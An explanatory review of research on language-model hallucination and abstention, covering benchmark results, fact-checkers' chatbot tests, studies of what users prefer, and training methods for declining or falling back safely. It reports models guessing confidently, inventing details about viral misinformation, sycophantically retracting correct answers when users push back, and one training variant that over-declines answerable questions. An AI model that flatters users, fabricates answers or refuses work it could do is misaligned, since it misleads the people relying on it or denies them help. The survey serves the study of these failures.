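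*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that accept images, using 6,069 pictures paired with instructions for a robot. When the instruction referred to an object that wasn't in the picture, the models abstained 41.3% of the time. When it could have referred to more than one object, they abstained only 2.6% of the time. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 lowered its abstention rate. Picking the wrong object would matter more if the robot were choosing between two bottles of medicine rather than two cups.

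### Obscure things and invented things

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found a different effect of reasoning in *HalluHard*. In one experiment they asked models 350 short questions. Some were about real but obscure things, such as works by little-known artists and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording but were about artworks and papers they had invented. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often, especially about the obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often. The effect may depend on how each developer trains its models to reason.

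The models were more likely to decline questions about invented items than about obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because invented titles don't appear in the training text, while obscure ones appear just enough to encourage a guess. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name could suppress the model's default reply that it doesn't know.

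It also limits what a test of invented or impossible questions can show. A model may reliably decline to describe a nonexistent painting and still make up the date of a real one.

### How AA-Omniscience measures guessing

The most extensive figures on real but difficult facts come from *AA-Omniscience*, the source of the conditional hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues used a program to write questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The program also removed ambiguous questions and tested questions on leading models to make the set harder. Each question has one short answer, and the models can't search the web.

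The prompt tells the model that declining is better than being wrong and that it should answer only if it is confident, so the results show how models behave with explicit permission to abstain. Even so, 35 of the first 36 models attempted at least 65% of the questions, and the other attempted 42%.

The table shows outcomes per 100 questions on the first version of the test. It combines the original results of Jackson and colleagues with later figures from Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, and from two articles on the news site The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. The numbers of wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from each model's accuracy and either its conditional rate or its net score. The fourth column includes a few partly correct answers.

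| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Conditional rate | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 40 | 7 | 85% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 23 | 22 | 50% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 39% |

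GPT-5.5 has both the highest accuracy and the highest conditional rate in the table, which is possible because the rate excludes the questions the model answered correctly.

The same calculation can make a knowledgeable model look worse than it is. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost the same number of wrong answers, and Gemini gave more than three times as many right answers. Yet Gemini's rate is nearly twice as high, because its wrong answers are divided by the 45 questions it didn't answer correctly, while Haiku's are divided by 84.

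A very low rate may also mean little. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, while Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate. Some published rates look like errors. The March 2026 page listed Claude 4.1 Opus at 0%, although its original accuracy and net score imply 49%.

### Similar knowledge, different caution

How much a model knows doesn't determine how often it guesses. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of the questions right, but GPT-5 gave about 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 differed by 2 points in accuracy but by about 14 wrong answers per 100.

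Google's models show the clearest change within one family. About 7 in 100 of Gemini 3 Pro's responses were neither definitely right nor definitely wrong, compared with about 22 in 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model gave about as many right answers as the older one and roughly 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. If it had become more cautious without getting better at choosing what to decline, it should have lost right answers too.

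The figures aren't precise enough to tell whether accuracy went up or down. Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56% in March 2026, 3 points above the figure implied by the launch results. But wrong answers fell by far more than 3 points, which suggests that Gemini 3 Pro should have declined at least 15 more questions in 100 and would have lost few right answers by doing so.

OpenAI's models changed differently. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, wrong answers fell from 49 to 37 per 100, while the conditional rate rose from 81% to 86%. The newer model made fewer mistakes because it could answer more questions correctly, even though it declined less often.

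xAI's Grok became more cautious. Grok 4 had a conditional rate of 64%, and in April 2026 Artificial Analysis gave a version of Grok 4.20 a rate of 17%, the lowest on its list. Without that version's accuracy, we can't tell how many right answers the extra caution cost.

A model that knew exactly when it was wrong would decline every question it couldn't answer, which for GPT-5.5 means 43 in 100. No real model knows this so accurately, so that rate is not a reasonable target. The net score favors answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and GPT-5 would have scored better by declining everything. But even a model with a selective error below 50%, meaning that fewer than half of its answers are wrong, can give many answers that it should have declined under this threshold. Identifying those answers requires knowing the model's chance of being right on each question.

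### The newest version of the test

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower as a result, so its figures can't be compared with those in the table. Across 86 models, average net scores on its public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, so memorising the public questions probably explains little of the results.

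Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gives about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and has a conditional rate of around 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a conditional rate of 11%, so it gives about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Carbon's selective error is about 7%, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than Carbon, so it scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, and Carbon scores higher otherwise. A person who checks every answer anyway might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1.

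Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest conditional rate, 4%. It isn't among the three models with the highest net scores, so its net score is at most Fable 5.1's 46. It therefore gives at most about 48 right answers per 100 and at most about 4 wrong ones. Compared with Carbon, it avoids at most a few errors and gives at least 10 fewer right answers. Argon would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did at least roughly four times as much harm as a right one does good.

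Carbon is better evidence than Argon that a model can be both cautious and knowledgeable. It answered well over half of a difficult set of questions correctly and rarely gave wrong answers to the rest.

### Long answers with citations

Most people ask for more than a single date or name. Each conversation in the main test in *HalluHard* begins with one of 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines or computer code. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test has to cite sources for its factual claims, and a judging program looks up those sources, including the full text of PDFs.

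In the first three subjects, Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if its source is wrong or doesn't support what the model wrote. This is broader than the definition used here because it includes true claims with bad citations. For code, they count any response that uses a package or function that doesn't exist, or gets the options of a real one wrong. The table shows the hallucination rates they found, in per cent, without web search and then with it.

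| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 → 35.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 | 74.0 → 48.8 | 32.2 → 15.8 | 53.8 → 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 25.7 → 29.0 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

Search helped a great deal overall, but with it GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Claude did slightly worse on code. On research questions, search cut the share of Claude's claims with a wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. However, 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's still contained something that the cited source didn't support. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so they often cited papers they couldn't read in full.

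A model in that position could leave out the detail or say that it had seen only a summary. This is also abstention, but from one claim within an answer, not from the whole question. Fan and colleagues observed much less abstention in these long answers than in their short questions. Their main score also wouldn't fully reward it. They check up to five claims from each response, so a model that makes five safe claims scores better than one that makes twenty and gets a few wrong, but the score doesn't measure how much useful information the cautious model left out.

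Outside coding, the error rate rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply appeared again later. In coding, the rate tended to fall, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

More reasoning had no consistent effect on these answers. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Both models cited more sources with more effort, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

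Small differences between models on this test may not mean much. Fan and colleagues compared the judging program with two human annotators on about 120 claims. The program agreed with them on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%.

### Chatbots and claims in the news

In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking chatbots about online claims that its reporters were about to debunk. The reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutrally worded question, then repeated it after publishing their article. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors.

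Several chatbots described an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. Grok and ChatGPT identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage from Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT supplied a broadcaster, a date and a street. Some corrected themselves once they could find Full Fact's article, but others repeated the mistake.

Full Fact doesn't report how many questions produced those 39 errors, so the count doesn't show how often the chatbots erred or declined to answer. Google objected that the charity had used outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers, and said the current Gemini website debunked the same claims. OpenAI also said the test didn't reflect the usual ChatGPT experience, and that giving the chatbots links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves mattered.

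Even if OpenAI's point explains the errors, a model that couldn't view the picture behind a link should have answered that it couldn't. Abstention should also be easiest to justify for breaking news, because hardly any reliable reports exist yet.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a more systematic test. Every day for ten weeks, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on five criteria, one of which included whether the chatbot expressed uncertainty and acknowledged its limits. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects.

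The chatbots' more subtle but common faults were presenting old rules or figures as current and giving a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. For most of these questions, a better reply than "I don't know" would give the rule, say where it applies and warn that it may have changed.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish some of their own test results in *system cards*, reports released with a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, includes results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult factual questions. Without web search, the model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 41% correctly.

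Mythos Preview therefore declined about a third of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Its selective error was 31%. Anthropic treats the net score as the main result on these tests, but a score in a system card doesn't show that the company trained with the same penalty.

According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, OpenAI disclosed little about how it built GPT-5.5 beyond general descriptions of its data and the use of reinforcement learning to make it reason before responding. The model's high conditional rate therefore has several possible explanations. OpenAI may have rewarded only right answers, rewarded abstention too weakly, or trained the model to search when unsure, though the benchmark doesn't allow searching.

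The fall in wrong answers between the two Gemini models has the same problem. Google may have added a reward for abstaining, but better instruction-following could have a similar effect, because the prompt in *AA-Omniscience* tells the model to decline if it isn't confident. The academic experiments could separate these causes because they trained the same model with and without the reward. A developer could do the same with a large model and publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers for both versions.

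## What declining costs the user, and ways to lower the cost

A developer who trains a model to decline more often also needs people to keep using it. Most of the scoring rules so far give "I don't know" the same score, usually 0, for every question. But the actual loss to the user depends on how harmful a wrong answer would have been and on what else the reply contains.

### What people prefer

*Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) reports four experiments with 300 American participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. 69% preferred a confident falsehood to a reply admitting that the model didn't know, and 61% preferred a reply that left its false statements unmarked to one that marked them. Both preferences weakened only slightly when participants also had to judge whether the statements were true.

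Someone who compares two replies for a small payment never has to act on either, so the falsehood does them no harm. The exact percentages are also uncertain because the four experiments had 300 participants in total. But developers often use similar comparisons in post-training, where these preferences would reward guessing.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a related bias, sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, which a statistical model then used to predict the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made crowdworkers more likely to choose a reply.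 No single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6%.

More recent work from Meta suggests that the bias is modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded replies from three datasets on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly agreeing. In hh-rlhf, annotators preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

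If people wanted more honesty when it mattered, the gap should shrink as the stakes rise. It shrank in hh-rlhf, from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes, but grew in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3.

Agreeing with a user's false claim is a different fault from inventing a date, so we can't infer from these two studies how raters treat "I don't know". The studies do show that preferences depend on who rates the replies and how the task is set up. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which users rated sycophantic replies as higher quality and were more willing to use them again, measures that are closer to what a company needs to know.

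### Whether people would leave

OpenAI had argued that models will keep learning to guess as long as the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield replied in a September 2025 article for The Conversation, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. He argued that users reward confident answers too, and would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it declined even 30% of queries. He cited an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings. He also argued that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, which is expensive for a free or cheap service but worthwhile where errors cost a lot, as in medical diagnosis.

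The 30% figure is doubtful. Xing based it on the share of uncertain facts in training text, but users don't ask about facts in those proportions, and many ask for help with writing or code. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it declined to answer 52% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

Errors can also put people off. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, found that people became more cautious after encountering deceptive information from a language model, but trusted the technology more when they saw advantages in using it. A better test of Xing's claim, which none of these studies ran, would give some users a more cautious version of the same chatbot and count how many came back.

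### How the stakes change the threshold

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user. If a wrong expansion of an acronym costs 1 point, Chow's rule says to answer above 50%. If a wrong drug dose costs 99 points, the threshold is 99%. Both figures assume that declining is worth 0. If it is worth u points instead, the threshold becomes

(L + u) / (1 + L)

where L is the cost of a wrong answer. If a bare "I don't know" annoys the user enough to cost 0.2 points, the threshold for the acronym falls from 50% to 40%, but the threshold for the dose only falls from 99% to 98.8%. Xing's objection is therefore a good reason to guess more readily about acronyms and almost no reason to guess about doses.

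The formula also implies that a model should decline more often when it declines more helpfully. If the reply tells the user where to find the answer, and that is worth half a point, the threshold for the acronym rises to 75%.

Declining also hurts some users more than others. A patient may have no way to check a doubtful dose that a pharmacist could check in a minute. Someone researching a forgotten painter may get "I don't know" constantly, while someone who asks about Einstein rarely will. Declining can also be dangerous, as when a parent asks whether a child has swallowed too many tablets. In that case, an uncertain model should at least give the parent a number to call.

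### Saying what is missing

The dog owner in *AbstentionBench* gave the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. "I don't know" would be correct but unhelpful, whereas asking for the weight would let the owner get an answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to identify such gaps. One of their example problems is to find x² + y, given that cos(arctan x) = x. A good reply points out that y isn't defined.

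They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 examples written by a larger model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On an unanswerable question, the reward was 0.3 for "I don't know", plus another 0.7 if a second model judged that Qwen had correctly explained what was missing. On an answerable question, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

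The table shows results, in per cent, on their test of about 2,900 questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the other two figures.

| Model | Answerable: right / wrong / declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 48.8 / 32.4 / 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4 / 27.3 / 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
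| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 / 22.4 / 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 / 32.0 / 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| No penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1 / 17.7 / 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B with five examples in the prompt | 70.8 / 14.2 / 15.0 | 66.2 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 / 12.9 / 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

Abstain-R1 explained the gap correctly more often than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. But it gave about 10 fewer right answers and about 10 fewer wrong ones per 100 answerable questions than the version trained without unanswerable questions. A 32-billion-parameter model with a few examples in its prompt did better on almost every measure, so the training is most useful to someone who needs a small model.

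The model needed the preliminary examples to give correct explanations. When Liang and colleagues skipped them, the model still declined 65.1% of unanswerable questions but explained only 8.5% correctly. The gains were smaller on Abstain-QA, a test not used in training, where the model's rate of declining unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%.

The reward has a weakness that these results don't measure. It scores "I don't know" lower than a wrong answer when a question is answerable, so the model learns to spot faulty questions but not to admit when it can't answer a sound one. It might ask for the dog's weight when a question leaves it out, but still make up a birthday it doesn't know.

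### Partial and hedged answers

When a model lacks the full answer, it can sometimes give a less specific one. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability that an event happened in 1923 and a 90% probability that it happened in the 1920s. Suppose also that the correct year scores 1 point, the correct decade 0.5, declining 0 and any wrong answer −3. The expected score is then −0.6 for the year and 0.15 for the decade, so the decade is the best reply.

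A model can also give its best guess and mark it as uncertain. This avoids the heavy loss of correct answers that Yona and colleagues found in their simulation, but the user has to decide which guesses to trust.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how people respond to hedged answers in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some wrong answers, so hedging reduces the harm from errors but doesn't eliminate it.

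Hedging helps only if the expressed doubt matches the model's chance of being wrong. Sharma and colleagues challenged five assistants' answers by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. If a model expresses doubt whenever a user pushes back, the user can't use that doubt to judge whether the answer is correct.

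### Failing gracefully

A model that edits files or runs commands can do damage that expressing uncertainty won't undo. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends abstention to any safe fallback, such as reversing the changes, telling the user that the model is stuck or passing the task to another model. The model earns 1 for success, c for the fallback and 0 for an error, where c is between 0 and 1.

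Standard reinforcement learning with this reward sometimes produced a model that always fell back, much like the abstention trap. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of a probability near 0 is a large negative number, so the first term strongly discourages the model from letting its probability of success fall toward 0. Suppose c is 0.4 and a model succeeds 1% of the time, errs 1% and falls back 98%. If each outcome has its own adjustable score, raising the score for success improves the ordinary expected reward at a rate of about 0.006 and the new objective at about 0.59, roughly a hundred times as fast. The model still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt falls back.

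The new objective also allows some attempts with little or no chance of success. If an attempt has a fixed chance p of succeeding, the best policy always tries when p is at least c, as under Chow's rule. When p is lower, the best policy still tries often enough that its overall probability of error is 1 − c. With c at 0.8 and a 10% chance of success, it attempts the task about 22% of the time.

Arora and colleagues trained one Qwen3 4B model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME, a mathematics competition, it got 79.1% of problems wrong at the boldest setting and 8.9% at the most cautious, and lost only about 3 right answers per 100. At least a third of the answers it still gave at that cautious setting were wrong, because it could solve fewer than a fifth of the problems. The instructions also had an effect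 outside mathematics, raising the model's abstention F1 on *AbstentionBench* from 0.47 at the second-boldest setting to 0.68 at the most cautious. A standard chat version of Qwen3 4B scored 0.59. This improves on earlier attempts to control caution through a prompt, though the model had trained on these exact instructions.

In the mathematics experiment, the fallback was "I don't know". In Minesweeper, the model had a better one, because it could stop taking risks and leave the board partly cleared. On 500 puzzles, a model trained only to win succeeded 67.4% of the time and hit a mine 17.0% of the time. With c at 0.5, the figures were 77.4% and 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that the fallback reward steers the model towards safer positions from which it is easier to win. They did not test coding agents, for which a safe fallback would matter more than in a game.

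### Looking the answer up

If a model can search, it can do so instead of guessing or declining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and the delay from searching subtracts 0.1. If searching leads to a right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, it earns 0.7 points on average, so answering from memory is better only if the model's confidence is above 85%.

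Storchan argues in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations* that OpenAI's recent models rely on search, and need to find and use good sources more than to memorise facts. On SimpleQA Verified, which mostly tests memory, GPT-5 scored 51%, GPT-5.2 39% and GPT-5.4 45%. Fan and colleagues found in *HalluHard* that models still make many errors when they can search. A model that depends on search also has more reason to decline when it can't access the web or finds nothing reliable.

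### A gate outside the model

A developer can use a separate program to block doubtful answers. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined such a program with an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The program scores each answer from 0 to 1 on three measures: how well three attempts agree, how little the answer changes when the question is reworded, and what share of its words come from the supplied documents. It blocks the answer if the average score is below 0.45.

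The test used three older OpenAI models and only 50 questions, 10 of them answerable. The table shows how often the models answered when they should have abstained or, in one case, got an answerable question wrong.

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

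The instruction produced nearly all of the reduction in errors. Adding the gate made no difference to the two GPT-4o models, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it removed one error across 50 questions. The instruction also made each GPT-4o model refuse one of the 10 answerable questions. Hintsanen reports this as 10%, but with so few questions the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%.

The gate made a bigger difference in a second test, which gave the models 100 questions and no documents. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction to abstain on only 62, and the gate raised this to 100. But the test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, and an answer given without a document automatically scores 0 on one of the gate's three measures. The result therefore shows that the gate can enforce a rule against answering without sources, but doesn't show whether it can tell true answers from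 false ones.

Using both safeguards takes about 22 model calls per question. Hintsanen considers that worthwhile in medicine, law and finance but not in casual conversation. To recover the refused answers, Hintsanen suggests letting the gate override the instruction when its scores are very good. The gate passed all 10 answerable questions. But when two sources contradicted each other, it also let the GPT-4o models answer 70% of the time, because they chose one source and repeated its claim consistently. The override could bring some of those errors back.
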